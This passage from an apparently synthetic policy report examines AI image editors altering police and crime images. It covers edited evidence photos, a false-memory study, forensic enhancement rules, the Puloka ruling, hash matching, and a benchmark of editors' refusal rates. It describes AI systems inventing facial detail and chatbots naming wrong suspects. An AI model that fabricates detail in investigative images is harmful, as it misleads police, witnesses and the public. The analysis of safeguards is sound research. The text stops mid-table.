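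In the second case, the White House altered a photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest to make her look like she was sobbing. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was at the arrest, told The Intercept (2026) that she was calm. An official responded to criticism with "The memes will continue", according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

Kushner then used the altered photo in court. The New Republic reports that he cited it as one sign of the government's bad faith when he asked a judge to change the conditions of Levy Armstrong's release, and that he also accused the White House of darkening her face. The photo therefore had a documented effect on the prosecution, although it is unclear how much weight it carried.

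### When police edit their own photos

At the end of June 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photo of drugs and equipment seized from a home where they arrested six people. An officer had asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to the photo. ChatGPT also shrank some packages, removed other items and garbled words on the packaging, including "Suboxone" (Bangor Daily News, 2025).

Hundreds of people commented on the strange text. The department first denied using AI and suggested that the packaging was foreign or a knock-off. Hours later, after the officer showed a captain the original, the department apologised and posted the real photo. Womack quotes the captain, Steven Goldberg, as saying that nobody in the department knew ChatGPT could make such changes (*Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*). The department decided to stop posting evidence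 pictures.

The false explanation was arguably worse than the photo. For a few hours, the police department publicly described evidence that did not exist while holding the real packages. It could correct itself easily because the officer had kept the original photo. If he had overwritten it with the edited version, the department would have had to photograph everything again or rely on his memory.

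The Vancouver Police Department in British Columbia made a similar mistake in late June 2026. It posted a picture of drugs and cash from a series of arrests around a busy transit station. The picture seemed to show $50 bills with the number 20 on them. Sergeant Adam Donalson told CTV News that the department had used software to remove the names of the accused, and had since replaced the picture with the original, cropped to leave the names out.

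Hiding those names was a protective edit, and cropping was enough to do it. The department instead used a tool that damaged an image meant mainly to show what officers had seized. One commenter asked whether the police were now faking evidence. Saleem (2026) reports that some people doubted the replacement too, in *Vancouver Police Just Swapped Their AI-Edited Drug Bust Photos For New Ones*.

In September 2026 police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photo of an officer and three music shop workers with a bass guitar stolen more than three years earlier. The caption described a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters mocked the valuation, and one priced the guitar at $600. The shop's manager said police had used AI on the photo because the bass looked "too blurry". These details come from News Wire's *Police used AI to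 alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article drawing on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ.

Police deleted the post after RNZ asked about it, and said the edit went against their processes. Under their policy on generative AI, staff are to label AI output and name the tool unless they have a clear operational reason not to.

None of the three edits is known to have derailed an investigation. Officers had already made the arrests in Westbrook and Vancouver, and the Auckland shop already had its guitar back. But the cause is clearer in these cases than in the Grove case. Nobody disputes that the edits produced the garbled labels, altered banknotes and false logo, and the departments had to withdraw their pictures because of these errors.

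Neither kind of refusal would clearly have stopped all three edits. Broad refusal makes an exception for protective edits, so the Vancouver police could still have removed the names. Selective refusal might also have allowed the Westbrook badge, because a badge in a corner has no bearing on the facts of the case. Under selective refusal, the editor would have refused to invent detail on the guitar only if it had identified a group photo in a music shop as an investigation image. Using an ordinary paste or crop tool would have prevented the damage in Westbrook and Vancouver.

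### Can an edited picture change what people remember?

A witness who sees an altered picture before talking to the police might later describe the picture instead of the event. This is not known to have happened in any of these cases, but an experiment gives some reason for concern.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, recruited 200 people in the United States and split them into four groups of about 50. The team included Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for her work on false memories. The experiment had four steps:

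1. Participants spent two minutes looking through 24 unedited images, which included news, documentary and everyday scenes.
2. They played Pac-Man for two minutes.
3. They saw a second set of 24 images or videos, which differed between the groups. For the groups that saw edits, the researchers had used Adobe Photoshop's AI tools to add, remove or change something in 12 of the images.
4. They answered a question about each original image, such as whether a bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence.

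The researchers counted any wrong answer as a false memory. The table gives the averages for the 12 images that had edited versions.

| What participants saw in the second set | False memories out of 12 | Correct answers out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The same unedited images | 2.27 | 7.94 |
| AI videos made from the unedited images | 2.84 | 6.98 |
| AI-edited images | 3.77 | 6.47 |
| AI videos made from the AI-edited images | 4.64 | 5.26 |

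The edited images raised the average number of false memories by 1.5, or about two-thirds, which is a large effect (Cohen's d of roughly 0.8). People who saw the unedited images twice still got more than two answers wrong on average, so about 60% of the errors in the edited-image group would probably have happened anyway. Videos made from the edited images doubled the number of errors, and participants who saw them were more confident in their false memories than the control group was in theirs.

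Edits to people caused more false memories than edits to objects or surroundings. In the group that saw videos of edited images, 45.3% of answers about altered people were wrong. Neither participants' scepticism towards official information nor their familiarity with AI filters was significantly related to how many errors they made.

All four groups saw the label "AI-enhanced image" on the second set, so the experiment can't measure how much a label helps. It does show that people form false memories despite this label, which makes an alteration sound like an improvement.

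Participants in the test saw each original for about five seconds on average, among 23 others, while a witness to a shooting sees one shocking event and may think about it for days. A participant who had never noticed whether the bride was smiling could have answered from the second picture. The results don't show whether the edit replaced the original memory, left it intact, or filled in for one that never existed. In all three cases, though, a detective taking a statement would get the same wrong answer.

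The researchers also did not ask anyone to pick a culprit from a line-up. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would stage a theft, show some witnesses an AI-sharpened picture of the thief, and test all the witnesses a week later with a line-up that included someone resembling the altered face. Detectives have good reason to ask witnesses which pictures they have seen, but until somebody runs such an experiment, nobody can say how often an altered face leads a witness to identify the wrong person.

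### Tips and juries

The claim about wasted tips is plausible, since police who ask the public for help have to deal with the responses. By 13 February the FBI had received more than 13,000 tips that month in the Guthrie case, according to Michigan Public's *FBI releases description of suspect, increases reward in Nancy Guthrie case* (2026). The agency published the suspect's height, build and brand of backpack, hoping to get more focused tips. Officials had said they were investigating all tips seriously (Fortune, 2026). But the total includes every kind of tip, and the FBI has not said how many callers had seen an altered picture. Gizmodo calls Grok's images of the suspect "a huge waste of time and resources" but gives no figure for police time.

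The evidence on juries is thinner still. Robinson's lawyers argued that courtroom cameras would bias the jury pool, but Judge Tony Graf refused to ban them in May 2026, according to KUER's *Utah judge in Charlie Kirk case rejects defense’s call* (2026). Graf has said repeatedly that he can't control misinformation outside court, according to an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center. In a later ruling, quoted by the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, he listed ways to protect a fair trial, including a larger jury pool, detailed questionnaires and thorough questioning of potential jurors.

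Those arguments were about cameras, but the same methods could deal with prejudice caused by an altered face. Lawyers could show potential jurors the picture and ask whether they had seen it before. The prejudice might also favour the defence, because in the Kirk case the false face led people to doubt that the police had the right man. In another case, an edit that by chance resembled the defendant could favour the prosecution.

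None of the image-editing cases here led to a reported wrongful arrest. Face recognition, a different technology, has been linked to over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

### False accusations without an edited picture

People also accuse the wrong person without using an AI editor. After a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island in December 2025, social media users accused Mustapha Kharbouch, a student who had nothing to do with the shooting. They posted his photo next to one of the suspect that police had released, and some claimed the two men had the same gait. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) reports that Kharbouch received death threats.

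His lawyers also had to answer questions from the authorities about where he had been that day. Investigators therefore appear to have spent time on a false accusation. Nobody has yet documented an altered image causing that harm. A state police superintendent said that the flood of misinformation had not helped the investigation. But public help did matter, because a Reddit post that someone forwarded to the tip line led police to the killer.

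Police had released videos of a person of interest in a face covering, which they called "enhanced". CBS News' *Brown University shooting investigators release new "enhanced" footage of person of interest* describes the videos as zoomed-in. People could easily assume that Grok does the same thing when they ask it to enhance a picture.

AI can also spread a false accusation without editing a picture. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect in the Kirk case. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above search results, wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the man the FBI wanted. In the Guthrie case, the sheriff's department had to rebut speculation about the dates of doorbell images the FBI had released, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *'Purely speculative': Sheriff addresses rumors over doorbell images in Nancy Guthrie case*.

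Refusing to alter investigation images would have prevented none of this. Some users might also have guessed a name for Good's killer without Grok's picture, as they did for the masked man at Brown. An AI editor can only stop supplying faces that make a guess look like a discovery. That would have removed the basis for the "wrong man" comparisons in the Kirk case. It would probably have made the accusation against Steven Grove less convincing, but might not have prevented it.

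### How common is the harm?

These are a few publicised cases, and nobody knows how many people edit crime pictures without hurting anyone. The count of harmful cases is also incomplete. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Grove case, *Incident 1334*, lists only one report, from NPR. A national broadcaster would be unlikely to cover a false accusation of shoplifting in a neighbourhood group, so a database that depends on press reports would miss it. The known cases therefore can't support any estimate of the risk per edit.

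The evidence of harm needed to justify refusing an edit depends on how useful the edit is. An AI's guess at a masked face is close to useless for identifying a stranger, so a developer can justify refusing to make one even if harm is rare. Sharpening the image of a jacket or a car is harder to judge. The Pretti frame shows that such edits can mislead people about something important, but people may make thousands of them with no bad result. Banning them all would require better evidence of how often they go wrong.

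Police could collect some of that evidence by recording which picture prompted each tip, where the caller saw it, which feature the caller recognised, how long officers spent on the tip, and whether the tip helped. Many callers won't know they have seen an altered picture, but they can reveal it by mentioning a detail the AI got wrong. A caller who mentioned the Kirk suspect's watch, for example, had probably seen one of the fakes.

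Such a record would first show the scale of the problem. If officers spent 20 minutes on each tip, and altered images had prompted 1% of the 13,000 tips in the Guthrie case, those tips would have taken about 43 hours, or roughly one officer's working week. At 10%, they would have taken about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks. Losing 43 hours would be a nuisance in a large investigation, but losing 430 could delay other work.

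A record of how altered images have affected investigations would separate invented faces from altered clothing and objects, and so test the argument for broad refusal. It might even show a benefit, if a caller recognised the right person from an altered picture.

Police would have to compare these tips with those from people who saw only the official release, because most ordinary tips are probably useless too. A single case would rarely provide enough tips for this. If one in 500 ordinary tips helps, there is only about a one in four chance that any of 130 callers would provide a useful one, even if the alterations make no difference. Several agencies would have to record tips in the same way and combine their results.

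Even a good record would miss anyone who knows the suspect well but doesn't call because they saw only the altered face and decided it wasn't him. To measure this loss, researchers could show volunteers blurry stills of friends and colleagues, some original and some sharpened by AI, and compare how often they recognise the people in each.

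## What forensic practice and courts require of enhanced images

Forensic examiners also have to get more out of poor pictures, and SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* allow any change to an image if the examiner works on a copy, documents the steps, presents the result as a processed image and adds nothing misleading. The last condition is the hardest for generative editors to meet.

### How an examiner enhances an image

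Suppose an examiner wants a better look at the robber's hand in the fictional petrol station still. Under SWGDE's guidance, she would work roughly like this:

1. Store the file she received untouched and make a working copy.
2. Crop the copy to the hand, and note the rectangle's size and position.
3. Raise the brightness, note the setting, and check that the light areas haven't lost detail.
4. Enlarge the crop with a named interpolation method, by an even factor such as 200%, so that the software doesn't have to split recorded pixels.
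5. Save the result in a lossless format, keep it with the original, and state in her report what the picture can't show.

A case report from the Ohio Attorney General shows how detailed such notes can be. For each picture, the notes list the width, height and coordinates of the crop, then the dimensions and interpolation method of the enlargement. Anyone with the same video could repeat the work and compare results.

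Even conventional methods involve judgement. For a small object such as a weapon in a hand, SWGDE suggests nearest-neighbour enlargement, which repeats recorded pixels as bigger squares, showing how few there are. But it can make a curved object look square. Bicubic enlargement gives smoother edges, which may suit a car tyre better, but it can make a picture of a tiny object look more informative than it is.

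Examiners can also try the more ambitious task of reversing blur. If a car moved sideways during the exposure, an examiner can describe the smear mathematically and design a filter to undo it. The filter's success depends on how closely that description matches the real blur, and noise limits it further. SWGDE's document, written years before anyone could ask a chatbot to remove a mask from a photo, adds that information hidden behind another object "cannot be replaced". This rules out unmasking as a forensic technique.

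### Generative AI under the same rules

SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) defines "enhancement" as any deliberate alteration meant to improve how an image looks. That covers redrawing a face as well as brightening one, so the term doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones.

A developer could make an editor return the same invented face every time, so repeatability doesn't quite separate them either. Using that editor would still break a rule in ASTM's *E2825-21* (2021), a standard guide to forensic image processing, against examiners introducing artifacts that add misleading information. For an AI editor, the source of the new detail matters more than whether the edit is repeatable.

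SWGDE has published little on generative AI. In August 2026, its *Current Documents* listed no title on the subject. The only document listed with AI in its title was a brief overview of trends in video analysis, issued in January 2021, although other guides may touch on AI. SWGDE's 2022 guide to resizing does not ban machine-learning methods, but it advises caution because an examiner may struggle to identify and replicate what they did.

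ENFSI, a network of European forensic institutes, published a manual on enhancing images and video in 2018. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code has required forensic providers to validate their methods since October 2023. A popular AI editor would be awkward to validate because it keeps changing. A laboratory that tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 would have had to start again with version 2.5 in September.

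### State of Washington v. Puloka

In March 2024, a Washington state court considered whether to admit AI-enhanced video, which Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* calls an apparent issue of first impression. Joshua Puloka, who faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting at a sports bar, claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury an enhanced version of a witness's blurry ten-second phone video.

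The defence expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a videographer and filmmaker who said he had no forensic training. He had enhanced seven videos for the case, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. He processed the disputed video with Topaz Video AI and then Adobe Premiere Pro, and testified that Topaz added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He didn't know what videos the software was trained on or whether it used generative AI.

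The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, he had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He made three main objections:

- Objects in the enhanced video had not kept their original shapes and colours.
- The software had created most of the pixels (the sixteenfold increase mentioned earlier) with a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed.
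- An analyst could no longer tell which frames the phone had stored whole and which it had built from neighbouring frames. This matters because a detail in a rebuilt frame may come from a slightly different moment.

The changed shapes are the most serious of these objections in a case about who did what in a few seconds.

The court applied the *Frye* test, named after a 1923 decision, under which the party offering a new scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Film producers routinely use Topaz, but the court held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had neither reviewed nor accepted it. The defence offered no validation tests or publications showing that such enhancement was reliable in forensic work. Topaz Labs said it strongly recommends against using its AI technology for forensic or legal purposes.

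The court also gave reasons that don't depend on professional opinion. According to Criminal Legal News, it found that the enhanced video showed what the model "thinks" should be there, and risked confusing the jury and starting a "trial within a trial" about the software. The jury saw the original video instead and convicted Puloka, who received a life sentence without parole.

*Puloka* is a trial court decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. The defence also had an unusually weak case for its tool, because its own expert couldn't explain how the software worked. In *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024), leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section support the ruling but think courts may eventually accept similar technology. A specialist tool with published error rates, supported by a qualified expert, would have a better chance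 of being admitted.

Federal courts and most states have replaced *Frye* with the *Daubert* standard, which treats general acceptance as one factor among several. Judges can also consider whether the technique has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, and what standards control its use. SWGDE advises examiners to expect a question about error rates. Someone offering an unmasked face as evidence could now answer with the miss rates Cooper and Farid reported, but those rates are high and would not help the case for admitting it.

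### Later rulings and proposed Rule 707

As of December 2025, Criminal Legal News knew of no published US decision approving generative AI-enhanced video as trial evidence. Courts will probably face the question again soon. University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) says that more than 80% of US court cases depend to some degree on video, and it reports on a study calling for clearer rules on video evidence.

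In a related case, an Arizona appeals court threw out a 10.5-year sentence on 30 September 2026 because the judge had relied on an unreliable AI-generated video. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation, and at the sentencing Pelkey's sister played a video in which her dead brother appeared to address the court. The appeals court upheld the manslaughter conviction. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, the panel objected that the video came from the sister's imagination and did not document an event.

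Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the figure in the video began by explaining that AI had recreated him from his picture and voice. The judge still relied on the video. A speech about forgiveness is very different from a sharpened CCTV still, but the case suggests that a label may not stop an image from persuading people. If a trial judge could give too much weight to a labelled video, a neighbour may do the same with a labelled "enhanced" image of a suspect's face.

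Federal rule-makers have proposed a new Rule of Evidence 707. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the tests that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony: the evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

The rule-makers published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Even if it is approved at the remaining stages, it can't take effect before December 2027. It would apply only in federal court, so it would not have changed *Puloka*, a state case that also had an expert on each side. It could matter in a federal case if a party tried to introduce an AI-sharpened still through, say, the police officer who made it rather than an expert.

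### Editing a face before a search

Most investigative uses of an image never reach a judge. Police often run a suspect's photo through face recognition software only to get a lead. They were editing such photos well before generative AI. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, Clare Garvie's 2019 report for Georgetown Law, describes how New York police replaced a suspect's open mouth with a closed one from someone else's photo, or pasted open eyes over shut ones. In one case, when a CCTV still of a beer thief produced no useful match, detectives searched with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom they thought he resembled, and made an arrest.

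A generative editor does the same kind of thing but leaves no visible join, so the person running the search might not notice. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) advises "extreme caution" but does not tell police to stop. It says police who use such a tool must compare each candidate with the unedited photo, never with the AI version.

In one example from the guidance, a search with a CCTV still returned the right man's mugshot, though with a low score. After a face restoration model had cleaned up the still, the same search didn't return him. The model had changed the shape of his mouth and added colour and detail around the eyes. NIST also warns that an AI-altered face may bring up strangers with high scores, and notes that nobody has studied how widely investigators use these tools.

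Checking candidates against the original image is sensible, but it helps least when the original is blurred, which is also when police are most tempted to use AI. A blurred original may be compatible with dozens of faces, including that of a stranger whom the software selected because he resembled the face the AI invented. An examiner could then truthfully report that nothing in the original rules him out.

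The check also depends on police and prosecutors disclosing the AI steps they used. *Digital Parallel Construction*, in Criminal Legal News, argues that they have an incentive to leave those steps out of their reports, because disclosure could expose an identification to challenge. The publication is aimed largely at the defence, and an incentive doesn't prove that police do this often. Still, NIST's document is guidance meant to raise awareness, so it gives a defendant no way to find out whether officers followed it. SWGDE's rule that examiners record every step would help, if departments applied it to searches for leads as well as to evidence for trial.

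### When the camera invents the detail

All of this assumes that the original shows what was in front of the camera. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is no longer always true. Phone makers are starting to build generative models into digital zoom and night photography, so a picture can contain invented detail before anyone edits it. The paper, by researchers at the University of Toronto and Samsung, shows a number plate on which the zoom turned an R into an A and an M into an N. In other examples, people's gaze and teeth changed, and brown eyes became green.

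Most of these additions are harmless texture, and the paper's most striking examples are hand-picked. But a bystander's zoomed-in photo of a fleeing car might mislead the police, who would have good reason to treat it as an original.

The proposed remedy is to store, inside each photo, a small program that can undo the generative step. It works like this:

1. The camera briefly holds two versions of the picture, one from before the generative step (x) and one from after it (y).
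2. A small neural network, trained in advance, turns y into a list of numbers for each pixel.
3. A second network takes those numbers and the pixel's position, and learns to predict the difference between the two versions. The camera adjusts this network for each photo.
4. The camera saves both networks in the photo's metadata. Together they take up 180 kilobytes.
5. Anyone who later wants the earlier version runs the networks and subtracts the predicted difference from y.

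Masud and colleagues compared this with a much larger network that estimated the earlier version from the finished picture alone. The table shows their results converted to a typical error on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Generative step to undo | Error with stored networks | Error from the picture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging ordinary photos | About 6 levels | About 6 levels |
| Enlarging text | About 7 levels | About 11 levels |
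| Brightening dark photos | About 4 levels | About 18 levels |

The stored networks help most with dark photos, where the finished picture doesn't show how dark the scene was, but they recover only an approximation. An average error of 7 levels could be spread harmlessly over the whole image or concentrated on a digit the examiner needs to read, so an examiner would be unwise to treat the recovered version as the camera's record.

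The method also faces practical obstacles. The tests used public image collections in place of real camera data, and adjusting the network took about three seconds on a powerful desktop processor, which is a long time for a phone. The study leaves protection against tampering to other work, and a screenshot would lose the metadata altogether.

A simpler method might suit investigators better. When the researchers saved the difference between the two versions as an ordinary JPEG, it was almost as accurate as the networks but took up 416 kilobytes instead of 180. For evidence, the extra space seems worth it, because any examiner can open a JPEG and explain the format in court. Phone makers would need to adopt either method for it to be used.

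An original photo may already contain detail generated by the camera, but later edits can still do harm. If a phone has filled in an unclear number plate, an AI editor that sharpens the plate will build on characters that may be wrong. Investigators should instead ask the photographer which phone and zoom setting they used, and whether they have another frame taken without zoom.

### From the courtroom to the chatbot

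Developers can use the line that forensic rules draw between adjusting what the camera recorded and adding what it didn't. These rules fit selective refusal better than broad refusal, because examiners routinely brighten, crop and enlarge evidence, and a developer that blocked those edits would be stricter than a crime laboratory.

But the rules bind professionals and mostly cover evidence that may go to court. SWGDE's guidance on synopsis videos extends to footage that police prepare for public release, but nobody has written an equivalent for X users who ask Grok for a clearer face. The *Puloka* court kept a video from a jury, but it didn't say that Racherbaeumer should never have made it or that Topaz should have refused to. Supporters of warn and mark could fairly argue that forensic practice regulates how people present an altered picture and leaves them free to create one.

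That argument would be stronger if the public had anything like a court's protections. In *Puloka*, a judge compared the two videos and heard from an opposing expert before any juror saw the altered one. On social media, people often see the altered picture first, without the original beside it, and nobody cross-examines the person who posted it. An editor that refuses to invent a suspect's face does a little of the screening a judge would do in court.

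Trained examiners would lose very little if AI image editors refused these requests, because they already have better tools. The State Crime Laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Video Results* (2024) lists a standard video-editing system and two specialist programs, Amped FIVE and iNPUT-ACE. Fredericks named Adobe Photoshop and Premiere Pro among the programs in which analysts can reproduce accepted enlargements. Photoshop now has generative tools, so a laboratory has to approve particular functions, not just the program. Researchers may eventually validate a generative method for producing leads, but police would want it in specialist software with a fixed version and a full log.

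Small police departments, local reporters and defence lawyers on tight budgets, who don't have a laboratory, are more likely to rely on ChatGPT or Gemini and might be blocked by mistake. They rarely need generated detail. An AI editor could pass their requests to an ordinary brightness or enlargement tool and return the settings with the picture, much like the notes in the Ohio case. The settings would be more useful to a defence lawyer than a prettier image, because another examiner could use them to check the edit.

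## Can a safeguard recognise these images and edits?

An AI editor could probably recognise most widely published police releases and most blunt requests to unmask someone. It would do much worse with an unpublished still from a doorbell camera, because the picture often doesn't show whether a crime took place. A refusal policy may require up to three judgements: whether the upload is an investigation image, whether the edit would add or remove facts, and whether the investigation is active.

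### Is it an investigation image?

Many security cameras print the date, time or camera name onto the picture. A vision model can usually read this text, which is good evidence that the picture came from a fixed camera, although films and games imitate it. The text doesn't reliably indicate a crime, because it also appears on ordinary footage, such as clips of couriers or foxes. A screenshot cropped to the suspect's face will probably leave it out.

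Without a time stamp, the editor has to rely on the high angle and the poor picture quality to recognise a CCTV still. Software that searches for live cameras can compare frames taken at different times. The program in *Automated Discovery of Real-Time Network Camera Data From Heterogeneous Web Pages* (2021) downloads four frames from a web link over 12 hours and checks whether the picture changes. The editor can't do this with a single uploaded still.

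An agency logo is the clearest visible sign of an official release. Police also put logos on recruitment posters and photos of charity runs, so a rule based on logos alone would block some harmless edits. It would also miss releases where a news outlet had cropped out the logo. Mistaking a forged logo for a real one is less of a problem, because a fake image presented as a police release can mislead people too.

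Provenance metadata could one day show that a picture came from a security camera. In August, ONVIF (2026), a standards body for the surveillance industry, announced a near-final standard for cameras that digitally sign their own footage. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on (Release Candidate)* applies only to video in two common formats, H.264 and H.265, so it would not cover a screenshot. A valid signature would also identify only the camera, not whether it had recorded a crime.

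The wording of a request may suggest that the image is a police release, CCTV still or evidence photo. Few people type "suspect" or "unmask the robber" about a holiday photo, though a novelist might. But many users will write only "make this clearer", and a safeguard that checks for particular words will miss these requests.

The editor could also search the news for the picture. A reverse image search compares visual fingerprints, but chatbots have often described the picture in words and searched for the description instead. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test in which Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten news photos. Only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer right. One chatbot mistook a photo of a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one of a kitchen shelled in Ukraine, because the same description fitted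 both. CCTV stills would pose the same problem, since a description such as "man in a hooded jacket at a shop counter" would fit thousands of them.

That test was harder than an AI image editor's task, since the editor doesn't need to know who took the picture. Chatbots have also improved since the test. GPT-5, the newest model tested, got just over a quarter of its answers fully right, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search.

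Timing may be a more lasting problem. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. Two days later it searched the web and answered correctly. Full Fact found 39 major chatbot errors about current claims in the first five months of a trial, and the chatbots corrected some of them only days later. In the Kirk case, X users asked Grok to enhance the FBI's stills on the day of their release, so a search that found the right answer two days later would have been little use.

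A developer might want to exempt films, games and AI-made pictures from the policy, but the editor would then have to tell them from real footage, which chatbots have done badly. RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had both called a protest picture genuine, although Gemini's own model had made it. Mistaking a real photo for an AI-made one would be worse here, because the editor would then exempt a real police still from the policy. Every chatbot in the Tow Center's test made that mistake with at least one real news photo.

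### Matching copies of known releases

Police releases are easier to recognise if the editor has a list of them. An ordinary hash won't find copies, because even resaving a picture gives a new one. A *perceptual hash* is a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture still looks the same. The popular version called pHash works like this:

1. The program turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels.
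2. It describes the small picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and keeps the 64 broadest.
3. It writes 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and 0 for each of the others.

The result is a code of 64 bits. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions where their codes differ, a number called the Hamming distance:

d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₆₄ − b₆₄|

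Suppose the still from the petrol station has a 64-bit code that starts 10110010, and a user's screenshot of it has one that starts 10110110. The first eight bits differ in one place, and the full codes might differ in 5. An unrelated picture's code will match each bit of the still's code about half the time by chance, so it will differ in about 32. If the editor treats a difference of up to 10 bits as a match, it will catch the screenshot and ignore the unrelated picture.

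If the bits were as random as coin tosses, an unrelated picture would come within 10 bits about once in 100 million comparisons. With a list of 10,000 releases, roughly one upload in 10,000 would produce a false match. The bits from real pictures are less random. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million photos, and the closest pair differed in only 6 bits.

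They also measured how much ordinary changes to an image alter its code. The table gives their averages, converted to bits, for pHash and two longer codes, Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash.

| Pictures compared | pHash (64 bits) | PDQ (256 bits) | NeuralHash (96 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated pictures | 31 | 128 | 48 |
| Original and heavily compressed copy | Under 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Original and small thumbnail | 2 | 18 | 8 |
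| Original and copy with a watermark | 8 | 26 | 5 |
| Original and copy cropped by 5% on each side | 11 | 83 | 6 |
| Original and copy with a black border | 17 | 101 | 7 |

Compression barely affects matching, but cropping and borders do, and screenshots often have both. PDQ's developers consider a difference of 30 bits or fewer a confident match (*PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, 2019), but a typical cropped copy differs by far more. NeuralHash handles cropping and borders better. A developer using either of the other two hashes could trim borders before matching and store several crops of each release.

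Small edits hardly change the code. In a still 1,000 pixels wide, a face 40 pixels wide shrinks to little more than one pixel in the first step. The editor should therefore still recognise a police release after somebody has given the suspect a false face, but it won't be able to tell from the match that the face is false.

A developer would also need to build the list. According to Microsoft's *FBI Most Wanted (Independent Publisher) (Preview)*, programs can fetch the FBI's records of wanted people and stolen art. But local police often post their stills on social media, so a developer would have to gather those from many accounts or persuade agencies to submit them.

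Hash matching can only recognise pictures that someone has submitted to the list. If a homeowner uploads a doorbell still ten minutes after a burglary, its code won't match anything. Even another frame from a published clip may fail to match if the suspect has walked across the picture or the camera has moved. Hash matching would therefore have suited the FBI's stills of the Kirk suspect, but it can't protect somebody whose neighbour sharpens a private still and posts the result in a local group.

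### Would the edit add or remove facts?

The instruction often shows whether an edit would add new content to the picture. "Take off his mask" and "put a gun in his hand" would, whereas "crop to the car" would not. The safeguard only has to identify what the edit would do to the picture, not what the user intends.

A request to "sharpen the face" is harder to judge, but the editor can measure the face first. The robber's face in the petrol station still is only about 40 pixels wide, so a crisp portrait of him would have to contain invented features. A slightly blurred face 600 pixels wide may need only a mild filter.

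Comparing the edited image with the original can catch changes that the instruction didn't reveal. Counting changed pixels won't work, because a generative editor redraws them all. Software could list the faces, objects and readable text in both versions and compare the lists. This might detect a mouth where there had been a scarf, or fewer packages on the Westbrook police's table. It would be less likely to detect a small face changing into somebody else's, because face recognition is also unreliable at that size.

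Whether a deletion matters also depends on the case. A request to "clean up the background" could remove a litter bin or the only view of a second robber. An editor can detect that something has been removed, but not whether a detective would need it.

### Is the investigation active?

This judgement is the least reliable of the three. A police appeal or a news report of an arrest may help, but an arrest isn't conclusive, and many local cases never make the news. AI models are also bad at dating pictures. On *M4FC* (2025), a collection of real fact-checks, the best score for naming a picture's date was 30.3%, compared with 45.0% for its location.

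The requirement also adds little to the policy. In the Kirk case, an editor that relaxed its rule after the arrest would have allowed more false faces just when people were comparing them with the mugshot. A developer could drop the requirement and make an exception for famous historical images, which are easy to match against a list.

### What four editors did in EditSafetyBench

EditSafetyBench, the test in Yang and colleagues' study of unsafe image editing, provides the best evidence on whether editors consider the picture and the instruction together. It has 660 images, with 30 safe and 30 unsafe in each of 11 risk categories. Half are AI-made. The researchers scored candidate images with OpenAI's moderation tool and kept the most clearly safe and the most clearly unsafe, so the set leaves out borderline pictures.

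They combined every image with the same nine instructions, which made 5,940 requests:

- Three neutral instructions ask for better quality, adjusted brightness and contrast, or a crop.
- Three risk-reducing instructions ask the editor to make the picture safer for a general audience, obscure harmful content, or blur private details.
- Three unsafe instructions ask the editor to add harmful content or make it more prominent or persuasive.

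The wording is the same for safe and unsafe images, so any difference in refusals must come from the picture. The researchers sent all the requests to Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, Alibaba's Qwen editor through its online service, and a downloaded copy of the open-weight Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of requests each one blocked, counting persistent errors as blocks. Some rows combine or convert the published figures.

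| Request | Gemini | GPT | Qwen online | Qwen downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe instruction, any image | 87.1 | 81.6 | 7.2 | 0 |
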